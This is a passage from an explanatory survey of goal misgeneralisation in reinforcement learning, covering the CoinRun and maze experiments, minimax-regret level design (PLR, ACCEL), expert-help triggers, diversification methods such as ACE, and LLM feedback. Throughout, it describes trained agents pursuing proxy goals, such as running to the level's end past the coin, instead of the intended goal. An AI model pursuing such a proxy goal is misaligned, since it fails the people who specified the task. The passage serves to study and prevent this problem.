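Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end. Their generator picked the coin's position at random, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, between a chosen starting point and the right-hand end. Agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. The rightmost fifth contains three possible positions, including the end itself, so about two thirds of these training levels had the coin short of the end, a far larger share than 2 per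 cent.

The maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still used the corner as a proxy unless the region was quite large. Mini and colleagues studied a network trained with a 5-by-5 region, in which most squares are away from the corner. It still missed the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes they analysed.

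Abdel Sadek and colleagues mixed ordinary levels with distinguishing levels, in which an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still do badly on the true one. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent. They first trained agents by domain randomisation, which draws new levels from a fixed random distribution each training round. In two of their three environments, agents pursued the proxy goal unless the share was about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

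| Game | How the training levels varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin in a random place in 2% of levels | Agents run past the coin much less often |
| CoinRun | Coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level | Agents collect coins anywhere |
| Maze (2022) | Cheese anywhere in a region around the corner | Agents rely on the corner until the region is quite large |
| Cheese in the corner (2025) | Cheese anywhere in some levels | Agents need a share of about 10% |
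| Keys and chests (2025) | More keys than chests in some levels | Agents need a share of about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish (2025) | Cheese and dish apart in some levels | Agents need a share of about 1% |

### Why the thresholds differ

These figures are not directly comparable. Langosco and colleagues did not test any share between 0 and 2 per cent, so the threshold in CoinRun could be below 2 per cent. The 2025 thresholds are rough because the shares in that study span four orders of magnitude. The studies also apply different standards of success. Langosco and colleagues report a large improvement at 2 per cent, while Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the same result as preventing goal misgeneralisation. The first description is more accurate because further randomisation still helped.

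The share of distinguishing levels also doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses in each one. If the cheese is a few squares from the corner, a mouse that goes to the corner and then looks around gets the cheese slightly late and loses little reward. Many such levels may do less to discourage the proxy goal than a few levels with the cheese on the far side of the maze. This would help explain why the region in the maze had to be so large.

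CoinRun may be easier because the coin usually lies near the agent's route. An agent that runs right touches many moved coins by accident, so it often gets rewarded in unusual places. Collecting the other coins may take only small changes to its jumps. By contrast, a mouse heading for the corner may never come near the cheese. This explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

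The best evidence about the thresholds comes from the maze with a dish, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the agent's input but kept the levels and rewards the same. One grid of yes-or-no entries in the input marks the position of the cheese. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the position of the dish. The extra copies were meant to give the agent a slight bias towards the dish, since the input otherwise represents the two objects in the same way. Agents with only one dish grid were fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were very rare, but with more copies, domain randomisation became much more likely to produce agents that went to the dish. The share of distinguishing levels an agent needs therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as on the levels.

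The length of training matters too. In the 2025 experiments, 256 copies of the game ran for 128 steps in each round, so 200 million steps took about 6,100 rounds. If each copy gets one new level per round, an agent plays about 1.6 million levels. If 0.1 per cent of those are distinguishing levels, the agent sees about 1,600 of them, compared with about 16 at 0.001 per cent. In the maze with a dish, agents trained with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralising when the team continued training beyond 200 million steps.

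### How a nearly optimal policy can ignore the coin

Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Training rarely reaches the exact maximum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it produces a policy whose average return is within a small ε of the maximum. They ask whether such a policy could still pursue the proxy goal.

Suppose 2 per cent of training levels in the five-cell corridor have the coin in cell 1 and the rest have it in cell 5. A policy that always goes to the coin has a return of 0.9 in every level. A policy that always runs right has a return of 0.9 in 98 per cent of levels and 0 in the others, for an average of 0.882. Ignoring the coin lowers the average return by only 0.018. If ε is 0.02, training may stop at either policy. But if every level in deployment has the coin in cell 1, the policy that always runs right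 has a return of 0.

Theorem 1 generalises this example. It assumes that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1. As before, C-distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of training levels and β of deployment levels. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- is within ε of the best average return in training,
- is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, and
- has an average regret of more than βC on the true goal in deployment.

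The proof constructs this policy one level at a time. In each distinguishing level, the policy follows behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal but falls more than C short on the true goal, which exists by definition. In every other level, it follows any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy goal, which is also optimal for the true goal there. In training, the policy loses at most 1 in a fraction α of levels and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of levels.

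The theorem proves that a bad policy can count as nearly optimal, but it does not prove that training will find that policy. It also does not predict the 10 per cent threshold, because nobody knows the value of ε for a real training run. If longer training brings the policy closer to the maximum, the theorem is consistent with the finding that longer training helped in the maze with a dish.

If α is 0, always running right is optimal in training. If α is even slightly above 0, an optimal policy must collect the coin in cell 1, but the incentive to learn this may be tiny.

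### Minimax expected regret

Average return gives a rare level little weight however badly the agent does in it. An alternative is to judge a policy by its worst case. Suppose an adversary sees the policy and then chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, to make the policy's average regret G(π; Λ) as high as possible. The minimax expected regret objective selects the policy for which this maximum is lowest:

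min_π max_Λ G(π; Λ).

The adversary can achieve the maximum by choosing the policy's worst level every time. These are the results for four policies in the corridor:

| Policy | Average regret with the coin in cell 1 in 2% of levels | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always run right | 0.018 | 0.9 |
| Always run left | 0.882 | 0.9 |
| Pick a direction at random and keep to it | 0.45 | 0.45 |

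Always running right does almost as well on average as going to the coin, but the adversary can raise that policy's regret to 0.9 by putting the coin in cell 1 in every level. The two objectives also rank policies differently, since picking a direction at random has a lower worst-case regret than always running right but does far worse on the training levels.

By Theorem 2, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, then its return under the true goal on the deployment levels is within ε of the best possible. The result holds for every α and β, and the designer does not need to know what the proxy goal is.

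The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in. A single policy can then act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret.

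Theorem 2 follows almost directly from the definition, because a policy with low regret in every level must also have low regret in the deployment levels. The same value of ε is also a much stricter requirement here, because it limits the policy's loss in its worst level and not just its average loss. It remains open whether a practical training method can find such a policy. The theorem is still useful because it identifies an objective that rules out goal misgeneralisation, whereas maximising the average return does not rule it out.

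The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. If the adversary always comes within η of the highest possible regret, the policy's return in deployment is within ε + η of the best possible. In the corridor, an adversary that never puts the coin in cell 1 can miss the maximum by 0.9. The guarantee is then worthless, since no return there is higher than 0.9.

It also becomes weaker if the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the coin in the corridor is invisible. Picking a direction at random is now the best policy under minimax regret, because any other choice lets the adversary cause regret above 0.45. If the coin is in cell 5 in every deployment level, this policy has an average return of 0.45, while always running right would have 0.9. The general version of the theorem adds this kind of loss to the bound. This matters in CoinRun, where a coin can be out of view. Abdel Sadek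 and colleagues suggest addressing the problem by adapting a 2024 refinement of minimax regret by Beukman and colleagues.

### Why the adversary should not just minimise the return

A simpler adversary would choose the levels in which the agent earns least. This fails when some levels are impossible. If a wall separates the agent from the coin in the corridor, every policy has a return of 0. An adversary that minimises the return can choose this level forever, and the agent learns nothing from it. No policy could have done better, so the regret is also 0, and an adversary that maximises regret gains nothing by choosing the level.

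Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this in experiments with the cheese in the corner. When they made the adversary minimise the return, about 80 per cent of its levels had no route to the cheese for most of the training distributions they tried, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels from the generator. Agents trained on the adversary's levels did badly even in ordinary levels.

### How PLR and ACCEL search for levels

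Unsupervised environment design is a family of training methods in which a program adapts the levels to the agent as it learns. Dennis and colleagues proposed the version based on regret in 2020, and researchers have promoted it as a way to speed up learning and make skills more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether two such methods also reduce goal misgeneralisation. In both, the adversary is a procedure that maintains a buffer of up to 4,096 levels.

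The simpler method is a robust form of prioritised level replay (PLR). It alternates between searching for levels and training on them.

1. In a search round, PLR draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current policy in them and estimates its regret. The agent does not learn from these rounds.
2. PLR keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret in the buffer and discards the rest.
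3. In a training round, PLR picks levels from the buffer, favouring those with high estimated regret, and updates the agent on them with PPO.
4. PLR then updates the regret estimates for these levels. As the agent masters a level, its estimated regret falls and other levels can take its place.

Prioritised level replay (PLR) ran two search rounds for every training round on average. If each round uses 256 levels, PLR searches about 3.1 million levels during 200 million steps of training. If 0.001 per cent of levels distinguish the goals, about 31 of those searched will do so. Domain randomisation would use each of these levels once, whereas PLR can repeat it until the agent has learned to solve it. But PLR can only repeat levels that the training distribution has already produced.

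The second method, Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), can also modify levels. After each training round, it makes 12 random edits to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the mouse's starting position. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels and keeps those with high estimates.

In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, because they never moved the cheese or the dish or changed the number of keys or chests. However, once ACCEL had found a distinguishing level, it could fill the buffer with variations of it.

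### How the adversary estimates regret

The adversary needs a level's best possible return to estimate regret, but this return is unknown in most environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two ways of obtaining it.

The max-latest estimator uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in that level:

estimated regret = highest return so far − average return of the current policy.

The oracle-latest estimator uses knowledge of the specific game to calculate the best possible return exactly, whereas the other estimator needs no such knowledge. In the cheese mazes, an algorithm finds the length d of the shortest route to the cheese, and the best return is γᵈ⁻¹. For keys and chests, the program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting three keys and opening three chests. Most environments currently have no estimator this good, so results with the oracle show what more accurate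 estimates could achieve.

The corridor illustrates the weakness of the max-latest estimator. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 and the agent always runs right, so it never earns any reward in this level. Its highest return and current average are both 0, which gives an estimated regret of 0, although the true regret is 0.9. If the agent instead runs left in one episode out of 20, its highest return is 0.9 and its average is 0.045, which gives an estimate of 0.855. The estimator can therefore detect the regret of an agent pursuing a proxy goal only if the agent sometimes reaches the coin by chance.

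### Results in the two cheese mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with each method for 200 million steps in the cheese mazes and 400 million steps in keys and chests. They then tested them on 256 distinguishing levels. The main results were as follows:

| Training method | Cheese in the corner | Cheese on a dish | Keys and chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Needs about 10% distinguishing levels | Needs about 1% | Needs about 10% |
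| PLR and ACCEL with max-latest estimates | Robust at 1% | Robust at some shares where domain randomisation fails | Does not select more distinguishing levels, and ACCEL does worse than domain randomisation |
| ACCEL with exact best returns | Robust at every share tested, down to 0.001% | Robust at every share tested, down to 0.001% | Robust at every share tested, down to 0.001% |

In both cheese mazes, the adversaries selected distinguishing levels much more often than these levels occurred in the training distribution. This supports the explanation that the agents improved because they trained on more of them. The extra copies of the dish in the agent's input had little effect on which levels the adversaries selected, and agents trained with these methods performed about equally well however many copies there were. Agents trained by each method also did well in ordinary levels, so the focus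 on high-regret levels did not noticeably harm performance there.

PLR and ACCEL took nearly twice as long to run as domain randomisation, because they also play levels to search for high regret. In the maze with a dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether domain randomisation would catch up with more training. At shares below 0.1 per cent, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most of the regret-based methods with 200 million. Extra computation therefore does not explain the advantage in this maze. They did not report this test for the other two environments.

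The protection was incomplete. As distinguishing levels became rarer, the adversaries found fewer of them, and every method except ACCEL with exact returns eventually failed while the share was still above zero. The team also tested one agent from each training set-up in a single maze, placing the cheese in each of 122 positions in turn. Agents trained with better methods or larger shares of distinguishing levels generally succeeded in more positions, but some that did well in most positions still failed in a few.

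The main results should also be interpreted cautiously because the test levels came from the same generator as the rare distinguishing levels in training. The experiments therefore show that an adversary can help an agent learn from rare examples, which is easier than preparing it for a new kind of change. Another experiment addressed this by restricting the cheese to a square region around the corner during training, then placing it anywhere at test. Domain randomisation led to low returns for every region size. PLR and ACCEL selected more of the levels with the cheese away from the corner and prevented misgeneralisation in some cases but not all.

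### Edits that create distinguishing levels

If the training distribution contains no distinguishing levels, PLR cannot find any, and ACCEL cannot either when its edits leave the cheese where it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried other kinds of edits.

In one version, the last edit always repositioned the cheese, placing it away from the corner with the same small probability as in the original training distribution. This version could create distinguishing levels, but it did worse than the version that never moved the cheese, probably because it also undid most of the distinguishing levels it edited. If that probability was 1 per cent, only about 1 in 100 edited copies of a distinguishing level would still be distinguishing. A version that sometimes left the cheese in place performed between the other two.

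In another version, the last edit put the cheese in a completely random place, or chose with equal probability whether keys or chests would be rare. This let ACCEL fill its buffer with distinguishing levels even when the training distribution had none. An adversary can therefore work without initial examples, but only because the researchers gave it an edit that directly changed the relevant feature.

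### Why the estimates failed in keys and chests

In the distinguishing levels of keys and chests, most of the 10 keys are useless because there are only 3 chests. An agent that overvalues keys should have high regret on these levels, so an adversary should choose them more often.

With exact returns, ACCEL selected levels that distinguish the goals more often than they occurred in the training distribution, and its agents learned to open chests promptly. With max-latest estimates, neither PLR nor ACCEL did so, and ACCEL's agents did worse than those trained by plain domain randomisation.

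Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute the failure to chests being rare in distinguishing levels, so that an agent is unlikely to get a high return there by chance. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent in such a level spends so long collecting keys that it has opened exactly one chest in every episode. Its highest and average returns are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0, although it could have opened three chests. In an ordinary level, the same agent might open three chests in its best episode and 2.5 on average, for an estimated regret of 0.5. The adversary would keep the ordinary level and discard the distinguishing level, which could correct the agent.

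ACCEL's level editing seems to have made this worse. Making variations of high-regret levels gives the agent more of the experience it needs when the estimates are accurate, but fills the buffer with variations of the wrong levels when they are biased.

Better estimates could come from a second agent that tries to achieve the highest possible return in each level, or from a critic's predictions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest both methods but did not test them. The second agent or the critic could learn the same wrong goal as the original agent. If both agents have learned to go to the corner, both will miss the cheese, and comparing their returns will show no regret. Similarly, a critic that values the end wall in CoinRun would poorly predict how much reward a coin in the middle of the level could bring.

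Abdel Sadek and colleagues are hopeful that the approach will improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret. Their experiments support part of this argument, since more flexible searches generally did better when the regret estimates were exact. However, the experiments did not vary the agents' capability, and the keys and chests result shows that a more flexible search can be harmful when the estimates are poor.

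### Levels that the generator cannot produce

Minimax regret protects an agent only against levels that the adversary can choose. In the standard version of CoinRun, an adversary could search every seed without finding a level in which running past the coin reduces the agent's reward. The adversary could find such a level only if someone first made the coin's position adjustable.

The designer therefore still has to decide what may vary, but does not have to predict which combinations will mislead the agent. For example, a designer who lets the positions of the coin, the walls and the enemies vary does not have to foresee that the agent will learn to move right. However, the method cannot help with a feature that nobody thought to vary.

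Shah and colleagues say that a central difficulty is anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation before deployment, and that designers often fail to do this even for image classifiers. The agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres illustrates the problem. Its developers sensibly suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but an adversary could choose an unreliable partner only if the designer had included one among the options.

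Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect designers to have access to a very wide range of situations through simulators and through learned models that generate environments. A learned model could vary features that no one had listed. But if it learned from data in which two features always occurred together, it might rarely produce one without the other. The levels it generated would then have the same gap as the original training levels.

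### Errors in the reward

The adversary also works only if the reward is correct in the levels it finds. Suppose the designer of the corridor game has only seen the coin in cell 5 and writes a reward of 1 for entering that cell. When the coin is in cell 1, running right still earns the full reward, so the measured regret is 0. Neither theorem protects against this, because the reward function itself describes the proxy goal.

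An adversary could even make some reward errors more harmful. Suppose that in one rare level, a programming mistake gives a reward of 5 for pushing against a wall. An agent that goes to the coin has high regret according to the written reward, so the adversary chooses this level often until the agent learns to push against the wall. Domain randomisation would rarely show the agent this level. The experiments did not test such a case because their rewards were correct in every level.

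Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable. For future work, they propose treating the true goal as uncertain in the rare levels that distinguish between goals, and looking for ways to make agents behave safely despite that uncertainty.

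## Acting when the goal is still uncertain

Choosing better training levels, including by minimax regret, works only if the designer can produce levels that separate the goals and reward the agent correctly in them. Sometimes every rewarded level gives the same rewards under both goals, as in the corridor with the coin always in cell 5, so information about which goal the designer meant has to come from elsewhere. Researchers have tried getting it from an expert who already plays the new levels well, a person who compares candidate goals on unrewarded levels, and a language model given a description of the goal.

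### Asking an expert for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent call an expert when it seemed unsure. They trained this agent with PPO on the standard game and called it the weak agent because they expected it to ignore moved coins. They trained the expert on levels with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 moved-coin levels, and whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its action for that one time step.

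The extra information here is the expert's policy. The researchers got it by rewarding the expert on the levels the weak agent had never trained on, but in practice the expert could be a person who knows the goal.

A trigger determines when the agent asks. The first five triggers use the weak agent's action probabilities. The agent asks if its most probable action or the action it has just picked has a low probability, if the raw score behind either probability is low, or if the entropy of the probabilities is high. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds by running the agent on standard levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks when its highest probability is lower than it was in 80 per cent of the time steps on those levels.

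They recorded the share of time steps in which the agent called for help, and plotted the average reward against this share. One trigger is better than another if the agent earns more reward with it for the same share of calls. They did not subtract a penalty for each call from the reward, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications.

All five triggers beat playing without help, even when the agent asked very rarely, and they did not differ significantly from each other. But the agent usually asked for help after it had reached the right-hand wall. It rarely asked when it came to the coin, whose position in the middle of the level was the difference from training. The expert's help lasts only one step, so bringing the agent back from the wall may take many calls.

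The team then tried triggers based on unusual observations, which they detected with Deep SVDD. This method trains a network to map normal examples into a small sphere and treats a new example as an anomaly if it lands far from the centre. They applied it to the game image in one version and to the activations in the second-to-last layer of the weak agent's network in another. As a baseline, they let the agent ask at random, with the same probability at every step.

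| Trigger | When the agent asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain action (five versions) | Mostly at the right-hand wall | Better than no help, clearly worse than asking at random |
| Unusual image | Not reported | Barely better than the uncertain-action triggers |
| Unusual activations | Throughout the level, with no link to the coin | About as good as asking at random |
| Random | Throughout the level | Better than the uncertain-action triggers |

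According to the paper's abstract, methods based on the agent's internal state react only after mistakes have happened. This describes the action probabilities well. The trigger based on activations did fire early, but for reasons unrelated to the coin.

### Confident in the action, wrong about the goal

An agent's action probabilities measure how strongly its policy favours each action, but not whether another goal would fit its training equally well. An agent that has learned to move right should favour that action just as strongly when a coin appears halfway through the level. Its preference may be weaker at the wall, because in training the game always ended there.

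Random asking avoids this problem by ignoring the agent's confidence. If the agent asks in 10 per cent of steps and spends 20 steps near the coin, the chance that the expert chooses at least one of those actions is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. One good action may not be enough to get the coin, but it comes when it could help. Trinh and colleagues likewise suspect that random asking does well because more of the help comes before the agent reaches the wall.

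To find out how much better a trigger could be, they trained two by reinforcement learning on the moved-coin levels. At each step, these triggers chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. One received the game image and the other the weak agent's second-to-last layer. Both did far better than all the other triggers, and better than the expert playing alone. These triggers are not practical, since a designer who could train on these levels with the correct reward would not need them.

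The trigger that received the image called the expert in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The trigger that received the weak agent's activations called the expert in 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin and 13.4 per cent without it. These calls tended to come near ledges, where the expert could choose the right jump. Coins often lay on ledges in these levels, so this was a good strategy for a trigger that could not detect coins.

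Trinh and colleagues conclude that the weak agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The experiment is good evidence that the coin is at least hard to detect there, because the second trigger would have earned more reward by detecting it. But their conclusion is too strong. The trigger received only one layer, and earlier layers may contain information that later ones discard. The trigger may also have learned to rely on ledges because they worked well enough. A probe trained to detect the coin from each layer in turn would be a more direct test.

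The result fits Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin did not significantly affect the critic's estimates. By contrast, Mini and colleagues' maze network did track the cheese, perhaps because the cheese's position varied during training and so affected the network's reward.

### When a call has a price

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended this work to 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen, and compared 23 ways of deciding when to call the expert. This time each call had a price. On a step where the expert acts, the score is

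r = R(s, a) − αR̄,

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step and α is a number from 0 to 1. If the expert earns 9 in an average episode of 90 steps, R̄ is 0.1. With α at 0.4, a call then costs 0.04, and 50 calls cost 2. With α at 1, leaving the whole game to the expert earns about 0 on average. The researchers scored each method across several values of α.

No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Triggers based on the agent's action scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. As before, the team also trained triggers with access to the expert and the test levels. In 15 environments, these triggers did better with the raw observation in their input than with only the agent's internal state.

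In the study's CoinRun test, the agent trains on easy levels and plays hard ones, but the coin stays in its usual place, so the agent mostly needs the expert's skill. A trigger that works well in this test could fail when the agent is skilled but has the wrong goal.

Danesh and colleagues' method for tuning their triggers has the same limitation. The agent cannot interact with the expert before deployment, so they simulated the interaction on training levels, using a deliberately undertrained agent as the learner and the fully trained agent as the expert. This simulation is sensible if the problem is a lack of skill. In standard CoinRun levels, however, both agents could be heading right, and the simulation would never include a case where the expert pursues the coin and the learner does not.

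### A guarantee and what it assumes

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper from the same group, examines whether an agent can learn safely from an expert and gradually stop asking for help. It starts with a problem that no agent can solve alone. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing indicates which is which, and trying one to find out may be a permanent mistake. An expert, called a mentor in the paper, can solve the problem by demonstrating the right action.

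Their agent starts with no knowledge of the environment and is never reset. They prove that, over T steps, both the number of calls and the agent's total shortfall in reward relative to the mentor can grow more slowly than T. The average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a call therefore both approach zero. The mentor need not be perfect, since the agent's performance is measured against the mentor's.

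The proof assumes that the agent can measure how similar two states are, and that what it learned in one state is a reliable guide to similar ones. The agent asks for help when it has seen no state similar enough to the current one. In CoinRun, the difficulty then lies in measuring similarity. A coin takes up only a few pixels, so an image with a coin in the middle of the level may look almost the same as one without it. If the measure uses the weak agent's activations, the difference may disappear altogether.

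Learning can also be very slow. The bound on the total shortfall grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. To halve the average shortfall that the bound allows, T must be 2²ⁿ⁺² times as long, which is 16 times for one dimension and about 4 million times for ten. The theorem shows that safe learning of this kind is possible in principle, but it does not give a practical method for agents that learn from images.

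Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Leading models scored 75 to 89 per cent when they had all the information they needed, but 4 to 24 per cent when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing or ambiguous. The team found that reinforcement learning can close this gap. Such training needs tasks where somebody already knows what is missing, so it teaches an agent to recognise the kinds of ambiguity that the designers have thought of.

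### Several predictors for the same labels

An agent that has learned only one goal cannot detect that another goal would fit equally well. Diversification methods address this by learning several solutions at once and making them differ. Researchers developed these methods for classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. For CoinRun, the label could be whether an image comes with a reward. A predictor that detects reaching the coin and one that detects reaching the end of the level would then both fit every training image.

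*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced DivDis, a method with two stages. The first stage trains one network with several outputs, called heads, which must all predict the training labels correctly. On unlabelled examples from the new setting, it also penalises mutual information, a measure of how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. The second stage uses additional information, such as a few labels from the new setting, to choose a head.

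The number of labels this takes depends on how different the heads are. Lee and colleagues prove that, to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to label

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

random examples, where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, 95 per cent confidence and a difference of 0.5, this is about 35 labels. If one head is always right, a single label is enough, as long as it is for an example on which the two heads disagree.

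The first stage can separate the coin predictor from the end predictor only if the unlabelled examples include levels where the coin has moved. These levels don't need reward labels.

It also matters how often the two goals conflict in these examples, a frequency that Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call the mix rate in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. Suppose that the two correct predictors each split the unlabelled images evenly between the two answers and disagree on 10 per cent of them. Their mutual information is then about 0.53 bits, on a scale from 0 to 1. DivDis would therefore penalise the correct pair and favour two predictors that disagree on half of the images. A related method, D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains the predictors to disagree as much as possible, which is right only if the goals conflict in every unlabelled example.

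Daniels and colleagues' own method asks for disagreement on only some of the examples. The user sets a lower limit on the mix rate, and training with two heads repeats these steps:

1. Both heads learn the correct labels on the training data.
2. For each unlabelled example, the method computes how likely the heads are to disagree. If they answer "yes" with probabilities 0.6 and 0.3, the chance of "yes" from the first and "no" from the second is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.
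3. It picks the examples where each kind of disagreement is most likely. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 0.1, it picks 50 of each kind.
4. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples and leaves the others alone.

This procedure amplifies small accidental differences that the heads begin with. Daniels and colleagues tested it on six image and text datasets where two features matched perfectly in training, with mix rates from 0.1 to 1. With the limit at 0.1, it beat DivDis and D-BAT at a mix rate of 0.1, but its performance fell as the mix rate rose. With the limit at 0.5, it was best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly below that. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. Anyone using these methods therefore needs some idea of how often the goals will conflict. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* similarly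 finds that DivDis and D-BAT are highly sensitive to the distribution of the unlabelled data.

These scores measure whether the correct predictors are among the heads. The researchers used the true test labels to match heads with features, so the comparison leaves out the problem of choosing a head.

### The ACE agent

The company Aligned AI applied an earlier form of this idea to CoinRun. In their 2023 paper, Armstrong and colleagues call the method the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) and say that, to their knowledge, nobody had used diversification in reinforcement learning before.

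The ACE agent first trained on standard levels and recorded which situations came with a reward. Each record contained the last two images, to show movement, and a grey bar that encoded the agent's action. The agent then explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward, going mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm used these steps, at most 2,500 in total, and the old records to produce two candidate reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

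A person then looked at two images, each typical of a high score under one candidate, and picked the one that showed the right goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using its own estimate of the coin reward. A second version, the prudent agent, did without the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. All agents played 50,000 test levels:

| Agent | Coin collected | Points above random moves to the right |
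|---|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent, after the human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Besides the single bit of information from the human choice, the ACE agent had levels where the coin had moved, which the standard agent lacked. Somebody had to produce those levels, as they would to train an agent on randomly placed coins. ACE's advantage is that nobody has to provide the reward in them. This matters little in CoinRun, where the program can calculate the reward wherever the coin is, but it could matter where new situations are plentiful and judging them takes a lot of work.

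Averaging the candidates lets an agent act before anyone has chosen between them, and it works best when the agent can achieve both. Suppose the coin is 50 steps from the start, the end is 100 steps away, the game ends only when the agent gets the coin, and each goal counts for half. Taking the coin immediately is worth 0.5 × 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.48. Running to the end and coming back for the coin is worth 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ + 0.5 × 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 0.88, so an agent that maximises the average should go to the end first. The longer route gives it more chances to die, which may be one reason the prudent agent got fewer coins. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, either choice ends the episode and is worth 0.45, so averaging favours neither.

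### Whether ACE solves the problem

The title of the 2023 paper, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, is stronger than its results justify. There is good evidence that the agent's goal changed, though. The ACE agent goes back for the coin in the level where the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall. The gap between the two agents, about 12.6 percentage points, is also far too large to be due to luck in the choice of test levels.

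The size of the improvement is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues describe it as more than fourfold, comparing 16.20 with 3.63. But the ACE agent collected about 1.2 times as many coins as the standard agent, and it still failed in more than a quarter of the levels. The researchers do not report a score for an agent trained with the true reward on moved coins, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures come from a lack of skill.

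Some of the gain could also come from practice, because the ACE agent trained further on the kind of levels used in the test and the standard agent did not. The extra 100,000 steps are only 0.05 per cent of the original 200 million, so the effect on general skill is probably small. The prudent agent is a partial check, because if it had the same extra practice, the 6.28 points between the two versions come from the choice of reward. Giving another agent the same practice with the "reach the end" candidate as its reward would be a better check.

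The experiment covers one game with two candidate goals, and the algorithm found the intended one. Asking a person to choose between them would not have helped if both had been wrong. In Keys and Chests, for example, a person would have to distinguish a reward for opening chests from one that also slightly overvalues keys, and two typical images might not show the difference.

Other researchers could not have repeated the experiment from the paper alone, which calls ACE proprietary and does not explain how it forms its candidates. Two of the five authors, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, list Aligned AI as their affiliation. The 2025 paper makes checking easier by publishing a loss function for ACE, though it marks the method as patent pending. It is not an independent replication of the CoinRun result, because it shares several authors with the CoinRun paper and focuses on classifiers.

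Armstrong and colleagues call their success in one test environment a good start and hope it is a first step. That description is fair, since they showed that unrewarded levels and one human judgement can redirect an agent, but only in a game where the alternative goal was already known.

### A language model as supervisor

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) replaced the human judge with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model. They placed the cheese near the top right corner of the Procgen maze and varied the size of the region where it could appear in training. One agent trained for 75 million steps with the ordinary reward. They paused the other agent's training after two thirds of the steps and gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its runs, written as grids of numbers with a list of the squares visited.

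The researchers asked GPT-4 how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80 per cent of queries, its answer included the possibility that the agent could be confusing the cheese with its location. It also listed other possible problems, such as changing walls or decoy cheeses, which the researchers left aside. They still had to pick the right suggestion, which they already knew from Langosco and colleagues' work.

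The researchers then ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and collected 158 runs. They did not train the agent in these mazes, to imitate a case where the designer can't calculate the reward there. Instead, they had GPT-4 choose between the two runs in each of about 1,800 pairs. It chose the run shown second in 56 per cent of pairs, so they presented every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

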